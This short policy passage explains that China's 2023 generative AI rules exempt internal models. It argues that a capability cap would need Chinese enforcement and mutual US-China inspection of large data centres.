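China already requires developers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment, mostly about content. Its 2023 rules for generative AI exempt systems that companies develop and use without offering them to the public, so they too don't cover the internal models that a cap most needs to include. A cap would bind Chinese developers only if the Chinese government set its own capability limit and enforced it inside companies. The US and Chinese governments would each want proof that the other was enforcing a limit, so both would have to accept checks on their largest data centres.
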